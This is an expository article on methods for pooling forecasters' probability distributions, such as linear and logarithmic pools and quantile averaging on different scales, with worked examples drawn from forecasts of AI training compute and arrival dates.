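# Linear or logarithmic: choosing the scale when pooling forecasts of training compute and arrival dates

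## What is pooled, and why the scale can change the answer

Pooling combines several forecasters' probability distributions over one uncertain quantity into a single distribution. People have long combined single numbers in a similar way. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that some 800 visitors to an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that the middle guess of 1,207 pounds missed the true weight by nine pounds (retold in Dietrich and List 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*). Whole distributions are harder to combine than guesses because someone has to decide what to average and on what scale. The scale is the form in which a quantity is expressed before averaging, such as a number of years or the logarithm of that number.

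Forecasts of advanced AI often estimate two quantities. One is the compute requirement, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) needed to train a system of a stated capability. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated it for a "transformative model", meaning one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, their medians run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if training resembles a human brain growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it resembles the whole evolution of nervous systems, a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, still draws on her work for its central value of about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.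 People nearly always write such figures as powers of ten, which already goes partway to choosing a logarithmic scale.

The other quantity is the arrival date. A forecaster can state it as a calendar year or as a waiting time, the number of years from a stated starting date until the event. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used both forms in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they asked AI researchers how many years it would take until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and reported the pooled answer as a 50% chance by the calendar year 2047.

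### One forecast, read in two directions

Suppose that a forecaster, Ana, forecasts the waiting time from today. She puts 50% of her probability on the next five years, 40% on the ten years after that, and 10% on the following ten, spread evenly within each period. Her density, the probability per unit of the quantity, is then 10 percentage points a year until year 5, 4 points a year from year 5 to year 15, and 1 point a year from year 15 to year 25.

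Adding up the density from the left gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which is the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. Ana's CDF, written F, is 50% at five years, 90% at fifteen and 100% at twenty-five, so F(15) = 0.9. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the quantile function, Q, is the inverse of F. Ana's 90% quantile is 15 years, or Q(0.9) = 15, and her 10% quantile is 1 year. Her median, the 50% quantile, is 5 years. Her mean is higher, at 7.25 years, because the few late dates she allows for pull it up.

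Surveys can collect a CDF by fixing either the probabilities or the values. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the corresponding numbers of years. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked for the probabilities. Both methods should give points on the same curve, but the pooled 50% point was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. The gap is unrelated to pooling, but it suggests that the way forecasts are elicited already distorts the inputs to any pooling rule.

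### Averaging up and down, or left and right

A second forecaster, Ben, agrees with Ana about everything except the pace. He thinks each stage takes nine times as long, so his cumulative probability reaches 10% after 9 years, 50% after 45, 90% after 135 and 100% after 225. On a chart of both CDFs, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, there are two natural ways to draw a curve between them.

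Vertical averaging fixes a year and averages the two heights. At year 15 Ana's curve stands at 90% and Ben's at about 17%, so the pooled probability of arrival within 15 years is about 53%. Doing this for every year t gives

F(t) = ½F₁(t) + ½F₂(t),

with F₁ for Ana and F₂ for Ben. This is the linear pool with equal weights; other weights are possible so long as none is negative and they add up to one. The pooled median is the year at which the average height reaches 50%. It comes at about 13.7 years, when Ana's curve is near 85% and Ben's near 15%.

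Horizontal averaging, or quantile averaging, fixes a probability and averages the two years:

Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p).

Ana's median is 5 years and Ben's is 45, so averaging them with equal weights gives a pooled median of 25 years. The linear pool of the same two forecasts, with the same weights, has a median more than eleven years earlier.

Yet the two pooled distributions have the same mean, 36.25 years, halfway between Ana's mean and Ben's. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the means always agree when simple averages are used, and that the quantile average has the lower variance. *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), gives the formula that explains the difference. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus a term for how far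 apart their means lie. The linear pool's variance therefore includes disagreement between forecasters as if it were uncertainty about the world, while quantile averaging leaves most of it out. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate this with two bell curves centred on −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their linear pool has two humps and, by the formula, a standard deviation of about 0.18. Their quantile average is a single bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as the originals, 0.1.

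Horizontal averaging keeps the shape of the forecasts when they differ only by a shift and a stretch, as Fakoor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*. Ben's forecast is Ana's stretched ninefold, so their horizontal average is Ana's stretched fivefold.

Researchers disagree about whether that is a virtue. Lichtendahl and colleagues favoured averaging quantiles, partly because averaging the probabilities from several well-calibrated forecasts tends to produce too wide a distribution. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reviewed 49 studies of expert judgment and reached the opposite view. A test at the 5% level would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them, and that of the equally weighted average of probabilities in only 2. These results may not carry over to forecasts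 of AI, because the experts were in other fields and mostly answered questions that could be checked soon afterwards.

Horizontal averaging is also ambiguous when a CDF has a flat stretch. If a forecaster gives no probability to years 10 to 20, the CDF stays at one level over those years, and any of them could count as the quantile at that level. Taylor and Meng therefore assume CDFs that rise everywhere.

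### Three means

So far "average" has meant the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Other kinds of average give quite different results for the two medians of 5 and 45 years.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, which gives (5 + 45)/2 = 25 years. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product, which gives √(5 × 45) = √225 = 15 years, three times Ana's median and a third of Ben's. The harmonic mean is found by converting each wait to a rate (1 divided by the wait), averaging the rates, and converting the average back to a wait. Ana's 5 years become 0.2 a year and Ben's 45 become about 0.022, so the average rate is about 0.111 a year and the harmonic mean is 9 years.

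All three follow the same recipe. Transform each value with some function f, take the ordinary average, and undo the transformation:

M = f⁻¹( [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n ).

The result is the arithmetic mean when f(x) = x, the geometric mean when f(x) = log x, and the harmonic mean when f(x) = 1/x (Singpurwalla and Lai, *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, 2020). *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a mean of this type as "just an arithmetic mean disguised by a change of variable". Choosing among the three means is therefore the same as choosing whether to take the ordinary average on the linear scale, the logarithmic scale or the scale of rates.

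An older approach, which Singpurwalla and Lai trace to the Italian geometer Oscar Chisini, is to ask which single number could replace every value in the list without changing some total that one cares about. If the total is a sum, the number is 25, since 25 + 25 = 5 + 45. If it is a product, the number is 15, since 15 × 15 = 5 × 45. If it is a sum of rates, the number is 9. For example, a pump that fills a tank in 5 hours and another that takes 45 hours together work as fast as two pumps that take 9 hours each. The right total is obvious for pumps, but much less so for two people's opinions about a waiting time.

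The recipe is commonly used for pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) applies it to language models' probabilities for single events and compares arithmetic, harmonic and log-odds versions. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, in *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs*, let the decision maker combine forecasters' quantiles with a generalized average. The second use is the relevant one here, because horizontal averaging takes a mean of years at every probability level, and any of the three means can be used. The linear pool averages probabilities rather than years, so this choice does not arise.

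For Ana and Ben the whole set of results, in years of waiting time, looks like this:

| Probability of arrival | Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Quantiles, linear scale | Quantiles, logarithmic scale | Quantiles, scale of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 13.7 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 135 | 112.5 | 75 | 45 | 27 |

The linear pool and log-scale quantile averaging give similar medians but otherwise very different distributions. The linear pool leaves a 10% chance of a wait longer than 112 years, because Ben thinks such waits quite possible and the pool keeps half of his probability for them. Log-scale quantile averaging leaves a 10% chance of a wait longer than 45 years. The linear pool and quantile averaging on the linear scale both have a mean of 36.25 years, but the mean from quantile averaging falls to 21.75 years on the logarithmic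 scale and to about 13 on the scale of rates.

Some of the terms are easy to confuse. When Cooke describes quantile averaging as a harmonic mean, he means a harmonic mean of densities, not of waits. At the 30% level, Ana's density is 10 points a year and Ben's is about 1.1. The harmonic mean of those is 2 points a year, which is the density of the ordinary quantile average at that level. The logarithmic pool is a geometric mean of densities, so it is a different rule from log-scale quantile averaging, which is a geometric mean of years.

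### Which number to report

Someone who has to publish one median for Ana and Ben can thus defend 25, 15 or 9 years from 2026 (2051, 2041 or 2035), since each is an average of the same two numbers. A planner may care more about the chance of arrival within 15 years than about any median. That chance is 30% if we average quantiles on the linear scale, 50% on the logarithmic scale and 63% on the scale of rates.

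For positive numbers that are not all equal, the arithmetic mean is always the largest, the geometric mean is in the middle, and the harmonic mean is the smallest. How far apart they are depends on the ratio between the forecasts. If Ana and Ben had said 20 and 30 years, the means would be 25, 24.5 and 24, and the choice would hardly matter. Compute forecasts differ by much larger ratios. If the medians are 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP, the arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10³⁵, half the higher estimate, and the lower estimate barely affects it. The geometric mean is 10³³. The harmonic mean is about 2 × 10³⁰, twice the lower estimate, and the higher estimate barely affects it.

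Some changes of scale don't affect the pooled answer. Dietrich and List give the example of temperature. Averaging several estimates in Celsius and converting the result to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first and then averaging, because the conversion only multiplies by a constant and adds another. The same is true of converting waiting times to calendar years, which only adds the starting date. An average wait of 25 years from 2026 gives 2051 whether one averages before or after converting. The starting date does, however, affect the geometric and harmonic means of the waits. Dietrich and List's other example is the severity of an earthquake, which can be measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. If the choice between them were arbitrary, they argue, an average of experts' estimates would have no meaning apart from the scale someone happened to pick.

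Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo proved in 1930 that any average with a few reasonable properties must follow the transform-and-undo recipe for some function f, but Singpurwalla and Lai remark that neither said much about what f should be. Whoever pools the forecasts has to choose f based on what they know about compute or waiting times, or else use a rule that does not need one.

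## Which pooling rules depend on the scale

Changing the scale relabels the values of a quantity but doesn't change anyone's beliefs. A wait of 15 years has a base-10 logarithm of about 1.18, so if Ana thinks a wait of at most 15 years is 90% likely, she must also give 90% to a logarithm of at most 1.18. A pooling rule is scale-invariant if its result doesn't depend on the scale either. We can test a rule by converting every forecast with a strictly increasing function φ, such as the logarithm, pooling the converted forecasts, and converting the result back. The rule passes if this gives the same distribution as pooling the original forecasts, for all forecasts and all choices of φ.

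The outcome depends on which description of a forecast the rule works with. When x becomes y = φ(x),

- the CDF keeps its height: the new CDF at y equals F(x);
- the quantile moves with the scale, from Q(p) to φ(Q(p));
- the density changes from f(x) to f(x)/φ′(x), where φ′ is the slope of φ, because the same probability now covers a stretch of scale φ′(x) times as long.

Changing the scale can move the peak of a density even though the forecast stays the same. In years, Ana's density f(x) is highest in the first five years, at 10 points a year. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so on the natural-log scale her density becomes x·f(x), which peaks just before year 15, at 60 points per unit.

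### Averaging heights

The linear pool gives the same result on every scale. When a value x is converted to y, the forecasters' CDFs have the same heights at y as they had at x, F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x). Their weighted average is therefore unchanged, and converting the pooled curve back gives the original pool. Ana and Ben's pooled chance of arrival within 15 years is 53% in years, in logarithms and on every other scale.

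This proof needs only one fact about the linear pool, which is that the pooled height at each value depends on nothing but the forecasters' heights at that value. It therefore covers a whole family of rules in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), which have the form

h(G(x)) = w₁h(F₁(x)) + … + wₙh(Fₙ(x)).

Here G is the pooled CDF and h is a "link function", which is continuous and either always rising or always falling. With h(p) = p, the formula gives the linear pool. With h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), it gives the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are an event's probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. At year 15, Ana's odds are 9 and Ben's are 0.2. Their geometric mean is √1.8, or about 1.34, which is a probability of 57%.

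With two forecasters and equal weights, the odds pool and the linear pool have the same median, here 13.7 years, because both reach 50% where the two forecasters' CDFs add up to 100%. Their upper tails differ widely, and the odds pool reaches 90% after about 24.5 years while the linear pool takes 112.5. This is because Ana is certain of arrival by year 25, which gives her infinite odds, and Ben's forecast cannot make the geometric mean finite again. *Combining Predictive Distributions* restricts link functions of this kind to forecasts whose CDFs rise throughout one common range, and Ana's and Ben's forecasts do not meet that condition.

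Converting waiting times to rates reverses the order of the values, since a long wait is a low rate, so a height of F(x) becomes 1 − F(x). The linear pool still gives the same forecast, because the average of the complements is the complement of the average. The geometric mean of odds does too, because the reversal replaces each forecaster's odds, and therefore the pooled odds, with their reciprocals. The geometric mean of the heights themselves, with h(p) = log p, gives the same forecast under every increasing φ but not under this reversal. It pools 90% and 16.7% chances that the event arrives within 15 years into √(0.9 × 0.167), or 39%. The same rule pools the chances that the event does not arrive by then into √(0.1 × 0.833), or 29%, which implies a 71% chance of arrival.

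*Combining Predictive Distributions* also describes a beta-transformed linear pool, which applies an increasing function to the linear pool's CDF values to make the distribution wider or narrower. It uses only those values, so the result doesn't depend on the scale. All these proofs assume that each forecaster supplies a complete CDF. If forecasters supply only a few quantiles, whoever fills in the rest of the curve may introduce a scale without noticing.

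### Averaging densities

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities:

f(x) = k · f₁(x)^w₁ · … · fₙ(x)^wₙ,

where k is the constant that makes the total probability one. A change of scale divides each density by φ′(x), and so divides the product by φ′(x) raised to the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to one, the product is divided by φ′(x) exactly once. That is what a change of scale does to any density, so the rule passes.

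*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) defines the pool with weights that sum to one. The same algebra explains why the pool has a property that statisticians value, called external Bayesianity. The group gets the same result whether it updates on new evidence before or after pooling, provided everyone agrees how likely that evidence was under each value of x. Each forecaster multiplies their density by that likelihood, and because the weights sum to one, the likelihood again comes out of the product exactly once.

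For Ana and Ben, the logarithmic pool has a median of about 8.5 years on every scale. This is earlier than the linear pool's median because Ana rules out any date beyond year 25. The logarithmic pool keeps only values that every expert considers possible, which Carvalho and colleagues list among its known limitations, so the 72% that Ben puts on later dates is lost. Within the first 25 years, Ben's density is flat and barely affects the pool's shape.

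If the weights sum to a number s other than 1, converting the pool back leaves an extra factor of φ′(x)^(1 − s). This happens, for example, when we multiply the densities with a weight of one for each forecaster, as if their evidence were independent. Multiplying Ana's density by Ben's flat one in years returns Ana's forecast, with a median of 5, while doing the same in logarithms gives a median of 12.

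Bayes' rule does not depend on the scale. If two forecasters start from the same prior and each sees independent evidence, the correct combination is the product of their densities divided by the prior, since otherwise the prior would count twice. The exponents are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to one. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of pooling rules, treats this case at length. It also covers a family based on Hölder means, which raise each density to a power, average the results, and undo the power. Some rules in this family are intermediate between the linear and the logarithmic pool. Dividing every density by φ′(x) divides their Hölder mean by φ′(x) too, so none of these rules depends on the scale.

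An invariant rule can still depend on the scale through the method used to choose its weights. Carvalho and colleagues discuss a proposal to choose the weights that maximise the pooled distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread. In years, Ben's forecast is much more spread out than Ana's, so he gets all the weight. In logarithms, his forecast is Ana's shifted along the axis, with the same spread, so the two tie. Another of their criteria, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pool and the individual forecasts, doesn't depend on the scale, because it uses only ratios of densities, in which φ′ cancels.

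Weights based on past accuracy can also depend on the scale. Taylor and Meng weight forecasters by an approximation to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gap between a forecaster's CDF and a CDF that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The sum runs along the horizontal axis, so it depends on that axis's scale. If the event arrives after 20 years, Ana has the better score in years, 9.7 against Ben's 20.3 (lower is better). In natural logarithms, Ben does better, with 0.52 against Ana's 0.87. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the true value, and it ranks them the same way on every scale because a change of scale adds the same amount to both scores.

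### Averaging values

Quantile averaging fails the test, as the medians of 25 and 15 years in the previous section already showed. It goes back to a biologist named Vincent in the early twentieth century, according to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, and statisticians sometimes call it Vincentization. With a function g for the scale, the transform-and-undo recipe gives

Q(p) = g⁻¹( w₁g(Q₁(p)) + … + wₙg(Qₙ(p)) ).

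Each choice of g gives a different pooling rule, and many lie between the linear and the logarithmic one. The square root, for instance, turns medians of 5 and 45 years into a pooled median of 20. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) characterised the rule by the fact that it preserves a common shape. This property also holds only on the scale used for averaging.

Two functions g and h give the same average for all inputs only if h(x) = a·g(x) + b for some constants a and b, with a not zero. One direction is easy, since multiplying by a and adding b comes undone in the conversion back. For the other, write u and v for two values on the g scale, and let ψ be the function that converts the g scale into the h scale. If the two averages agree, then

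ψ((u + v)/2) = (ψ(u) + ψ(v))/2.

The graph of ψ therefore meets the straight line between any two of its points at the halfway mark. Applying the same equation to each half shows that it also meets the line at the quarter marks, then at the eighths, and so on. A continuous function that does this for every pair of points is a straight line. Natural and base-10 logarithms thus give the same pool, because they differ only by a constant factor. Logarithms of years and of days also give the same pool, because they differ only by an added constant. Years and the logarithm of years don't give the same pool, because the graph of one against the other is curved.

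The factor φ′ does not cancel here because the density of the quantile average is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities, each taken at that forecaster's own quantile. At the 50% level, those quantiles are 5 years for Ana and 45 years for Ben. Changing to logarithms therefore multiplies her density by 5 and his by 45, so the mean has no common factor to take out.

A rule that combines the forecasters' values at each probability level can be scale-invariant only if its answer at every level is one of those values. Suppose a rule pools 5 and 45 into some other value, such as 25. If we switch to a scale that leaves 5 and 45 unchanged but moves 25 to 30, the rule has the same two inputs and gives 25 again. To be scale-invariant, it would have to give 30, which is its first answer converted to the new scale.

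The median does not depend on the scale when the number of forecasters is odd, because an increasing change of scale keeps the forecasters in the same order and leaves the same one in the middle. Suppose Carla joins the other two forecasters and spreads her probability evenly over waits between 5.5 and 6.5 years. The three medians are then 5, 6 and 45 years, and the middle one is 6 on every scale. Taylor and Meng report an earlier result that the median of the curves' heights at each value gives the same curve as the median of their values at each height.

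With an even number of forecasters, the usual convention is to take the midpoint of the two middle quantiles, which is an average and so depends on the scale. For Ana and Ben alone, it is the same as quantile averaging. The midpoint of the two middle heights does not depend on the scale. In a large panel, the two middle forecasters will usually be close together, so the choice between the two midpoints will hardly matter. Small or changing panels need more care. The organisers of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, whose data Taylor and Meng used, combined forecasts of weekly deaths first by quantile averaging, then from July 2020 by the median, and from November 2021 by weighted quantile averaging. The number of teams varied over time, so the median they used would have been strictly independent of the scale in some weeks and not in others.

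Trimming, which leaves out some forecasts before averaging the rest, also depends on the scale in some versions but not in others. Taylor and Meng describe two versions, both followed by a linear pool. One ranks the forecasters by their means and drops whole forecasts at the ends of the ranking. On the linear scale, the means are 6 years for Carla, 7.25 for Ana and 65.25 for Ben, so dropping the lowest and highest leaves only Ana's forecast. On the logarithmic scale, the ranking uses geometric means. Ana's is only 4.5 years, because she gives much probability to very short waits, while Carla's is still about 6, so trimming leaves only Carla's forecast. The other version trims the heights separately at each value, and its result doesn't depend on the scale.

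The spread-adjusted linear pool, another proposal in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, shrinks or stretches each forecast around its median by a factor c and then takes the linear pool. Weather forecasters, who devised the method, have estimated values of c from 0.65 to 1.03. The adjustment changes the forecast values themselves, so the result depends on the scale. With c = 0.5, Ana's 90% quantile moves halfway from 15 years towards her median of 5, to 10 years on the linear scale or 8.7 on the logarithmic scale.

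### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between vertical and horizontal averaging. They draw parallel lines across the chart of CDFs, sloping down to the right at an angle θ from the horizontal. Each line crosses every forecaster's CDF once, and averaging the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the crossing points gives a point on the pooled CDF. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging, and 90° gives the linear pool. They show that the pooled mean is the same at every angle. If the forecasts differ only in location and share a symmetric, single-peaked shape, the pooled variance rises with the angle. They suggest choosing θ from past data.

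The meaning of an angle depends on the units on the horizontal axis. At 45°, with waits in years, a line drops from 100% to 0% over one year. That is practically vertical next to forecasts that run for decades, and Ana and Ben's pooled median is 13.9 years. With waits in centuries, the same drop takes a hundred years, and the median is 20.9 years. The units matter because the method, as Taylor and Meng also describe it, moves each quantile Q(p) to the right by p/tan θ, takes the linear pool, and moves the result back. Since p is a probability and Q(p) is a number of years, 1/tan θ must also be a number of years.

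They remove the effect of units by rescaling the horizontal axis to length one, and suggest that the axis should cover at least the range from the lowest 1% quantile to the highest 99% quantile. For Ana and Ben, that range is 0.1 to 216 years. After rescaling, switching from years to centuries doesn't change the result, but switching to logarithms does. At an angle of 45°, the median is 22.6 years on a linear axis and 16.4 years on a logarithmic one. The choice of scale matters less as the angle approaches 90°, where the method becomes the linear pool.

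### The size of the gap

For two positive values, one r times the other, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of

(1 + r) / (2√r).

This is 1.06 when r is 2, 1.67 when r is 9, and 5.05 when r is 100. For large r it is close to half the square root of r, so it is about 500 for two compute estimates six orders of magnitude apart.

Ben's quantiles are nine times Ana's at every probability level, so averaging quantiles on the linear scale gives values five-thirds as large as on the logarithmic scale at every level. In most panels, the ratio between the two results varies by level. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 20 years, but one has 10% and 90% quantiles of 10 and 40 years and the other has 2 and 200. The pooled median is 20 years on either scale. The pooled 90% quantile is 120 years on the linear scale and 89 on the logarithmic scale, and the pooled 10% quantile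 is 6 years on the linear scale and 4.5 on the logarithmic scale. So even when forecasters agree on the median, the choice of scale may matter if anything depends on the tails.

For a large panel, it is convenient to assume that the forecasters' values at a given level are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, the arithmetic mean is exp(s²/2) times the geometric mean. This ratio grows much faster than the disagreement because the exponent contains the square of s. The ratio is only 1.27 when the standard deviation is a factor of two, but it is 14 when the standard deviation is one order of magnitude (s of about 2.3), about 40,000 at two orders, and 2 × 10¹⁰ at three.

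Real panels will rarely show a gap that large, because the lognormal mean depends on extreme values that a small panel is unlikely to contain. The arithmetic mean of five estimates cannot exceed the highest of them, and is about a fifth of the highest when that estimate is far above the rest. With a spread of three orders of magnitude, the highest of five would on average lie about three and a half orders above the centre, so the typical gap is nearer three orders than ten. The gap also depends almost entirely on the panel's most pessimistic member. For small disagreements both formulas reduce to 1 + s²/2, so when forecasters differ by 20%, the choice of scale changes the answer by about 2%.

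### Which mean the pool preserves

The theorem in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, that quantile averaging keeps the linear pool's mean and has no greater variance, has a short proof. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all levels p from 0 to 1. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles and then averaging over p gives the same number as doing it in the opposite order, which is the average of the forecasters' means. The linear pool has that mean too. For the variance, compare the average squares. At each level, the square of an average is no greater than the average of the squares:

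(w₁Q₁ + … + wₙQₙ)² ≤ w₁Q₁² + … + wₙQₙ².

Averaged over all levels, the left side is the mean square of the quantile average and the right side is that of the linear pool. The two pools have the same mean, so the variance of the quantile average is no larger than that of the linear pool. The same argument works for any convex function in place of the square, including every higher even power. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches a similar result for the entropy associated with the CRPS, and gives conditions under which the narrower quantile pool is not overconfident.

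The proof applies to g(x) as well as to x in years or FLOP, for any g for which the means exist. Because the linear pool is the same distribution on every scale, it can serve as a single benchmark for all the quantile averages. Log-scale quantile averaging therefore preserves the linear pool's mean logarithm, and so its geometric mean, without increasing the variance of the logarithm. However, the ordinary mean can fall. Converting logarithms back into years uses the exponential function, which curves upwards, so the inequality above shows that the ordinary mean cannot rise.

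Ana and Ben's pools have these means and spreads:

| | Linear pool | Quantiles, linear scale | Quantiles, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, in years | 36.25 | 36.25 | 21.75 |
| Standard deviation, in years | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Geometric mean, in years | 13.5 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Standard deviation of the natural logarithm | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Anyone who defends quantile averaging by saying that it preserves the mean has already chosen a scale, because averaging quantiles on the linear scale raises the geometric mean and averaging them on the logarithmic scale lowers the arithmetic mean.

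The last table lists the pooled median, in years, that each rule gives for Ana and Ben when their forecasts are pooled in years and when they are pooled in logarithms. Weights are equal unless otherwise noted, and Carla is included only where she is named.

| Rule | Scale-invariant? | Median, pooled in years | Median, pooled in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Geometric mean of odds at each value | Yes | 13.7 | 13.7 |
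| Logarithmic pool, weights ½ and ½ | Yes | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Product of densities, weights 1 and 1 | No | 5 | 12 |
| Quantile averaging | No | 25 | 15 |
| Median, odd number (with Carla) | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Median, even number, midpoint of quantiles | No | 25 | 15 |
| Median, even number, midpoint of heights | Yes | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Trimming by means (with Carla) | No | 5 | 6 |
| Trimming at each value (with Carla) | Yes | 6 | 6 |
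| Spread-adjusted linear pool, c = 0.8 | No | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| Averaging at 45° on a rescaled axis | No | 22.6 | 16.4 |

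## Filling in a distribution from a few quantiles

Most forecasters give only two or three quantiles, so someone has to fill in the rest of each distribution before using the linear pool. Whether they do this on a linear or logarithmic scale can affect the result, even though the pooling rule is scale-invariant. Averaging quantiles avoids this step, as Cooke points out, because one can average the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% answers directly.

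### Two answers on two axes

Suppose that Dana puts the 10% quantile of the compute requirement at 10²⁶ FLOP and the median at 10³⁰. Her answers imply that the probability of a requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP is somewhere between 10% and 50%. The simplest way to get a single figure is to join her two points with a straight line. On a linear axis, this gives

10% + 40% × (10²⁸ − 10²⁶)/(10³⁰ − 10²⁶) = 10.4%.

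On a logarithmic axis it gives

10% + 40% × (28 − 26)/(30 − 26) = 30%.

The value 10²⁸ is halfway between her two answers in powers of ten, but only about 1% of the way up from the lower one in FLOP. In general, if the upper answer is r times the lower one, the logarithmic line puts half of the probability between them below their geometric mean, while the linear line puts 1/(1 + √r) of it there. The linear share is a third when r is 4 and about 1% when r is 10,000.

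The difference also affects the linear pool. Eli's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 10²⁵, 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, and Dana's 90% quantile is 10³⁴. Eli's probability below 10²⁸ is 50% on either axis because he gave 10²⁸ as his median. With the same answers and equal weights, the pooled probability below 10²⁸ is 30% if the curves are straight on a linear axis and 40% if they are straight on a logarithmic one. The pooled median is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the first case, about 13 times the 7 × 10²⁸ in the second.

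### Beyond the outermost answers

Joining the answers with straight lines doesn't define the curve below the lowest answer or above the highest. *Density forecast transformations* (2024), which works with forecasts of inflation, joins 99 quantiles this way and extends the first and last segments at the same slope. Only 1% of the probability lies beyond each end of its quantiles, but Dana's three answers leave 10% at each end. Extending her lowest segment to the left on a linear axis puts almost all of that 10% below zero FLOP, which implies that training could need a negative amount of computation. On a logarithmic axis, the same method gives a curve that reaches 0% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 100% at 10³⁵.

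*Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a paper on electricity forecasting, describes two other ways to finish the curve. One is to fix a lowest and a highest possible value and interpolate out to them, and the other is to use a formula for the tails. Zero is a natural lower bound on a linear axis, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone has to choose a positive bound on a logarithmic axis.

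In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks, Bien and colleagues (2022) tested how much the tail formula matters. They took 23 quantiles from a lognormal distribution and rebuilt it with a smooth curve through the quantiles and either normal tails or much heavier Cauchy tails. The rebuilt CDFs looked nearly the same as the original, but their logarithmic scores diverged widely for outcomes in the tails. They concluded that quantiles can pin down the middle of a distribution reasonably well but not its tails.

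With only three answers, the middle is also uncertain and the tails hold much more of the probability. The R package described in *Package {distfromq}* uses normal tails by default. A normal tail fitted in FLOP to Dana's 10% quantile and median again puts almost 10% of her probability below zero. Fitting the normal tail in logarithms avoids that and puts her 1% quantile at about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Extending the straight line on the same logarithmic axis puts it at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

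### Gamma and lognormal curves

Another approach is to choose a family of smooth curves and find the member that best matches the answers. The gamma distribution has a density proportional to

x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ),

where the shape k determines the ratios between quantiles and the scale parameter θ stretches the whole curve. It allows only positive values. Its upper tail falls off exponentially once x is well above θ. The lognormal also allows only positive values, but its upper tail falls more slowly. The tails of both curves extend without limit, and their shape follows from the formula, whatever the forecaster thinks about extreme values.

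The gamma and lognormal families each have two parameters, so either can match any two of Dana's answers. If we fit them to her 10% quantile and median, the gamma gives a 22% chance of a requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP and the lognormal gives 26%. They differ far more at high values. The lognormal is symmetric about its median on a logarithmic axis, which puts its 90% quantile at 10³⁴ FLOP. The gamma's 90% quantile is about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, less than 1/200 as large.

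Dana's actual answer for the 90% quantile was 10³⁴, so the lognormal happens to match all three of her answers. Under the gamma, the probability of a requirement above 10³⁴ is about 10⁻⁵⁶, but she put it at 10%. No other gamma would match her answers, because k alone determines both the ratio of the median to the 10% quantile and the ratio of the 90% quantile to the median. A lognormal is also restricted, because it makes those two ratios equal.

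### Adding the least information

Cooke's method for combining expert judgments, known as the Classical Model, uses a general principle to fill in the curve. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how it works. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst then looks for the distribution that matches these answers and otherwise adds as little information as possible relative to a background distribution. For a density f and a background g, the relative information is

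∫ f(x) · ln( f(x)/g(x) ) dx.

The answers fix the total probability in each interval, and the integral is smallest when the density f is a constant multiple of the background g within the interval. With a uniform background, the density is constant between answers, so the CDF is straight there on a linear axis. With a log-uniform background, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, the CDF is straight between answers on a logarithmic axis.

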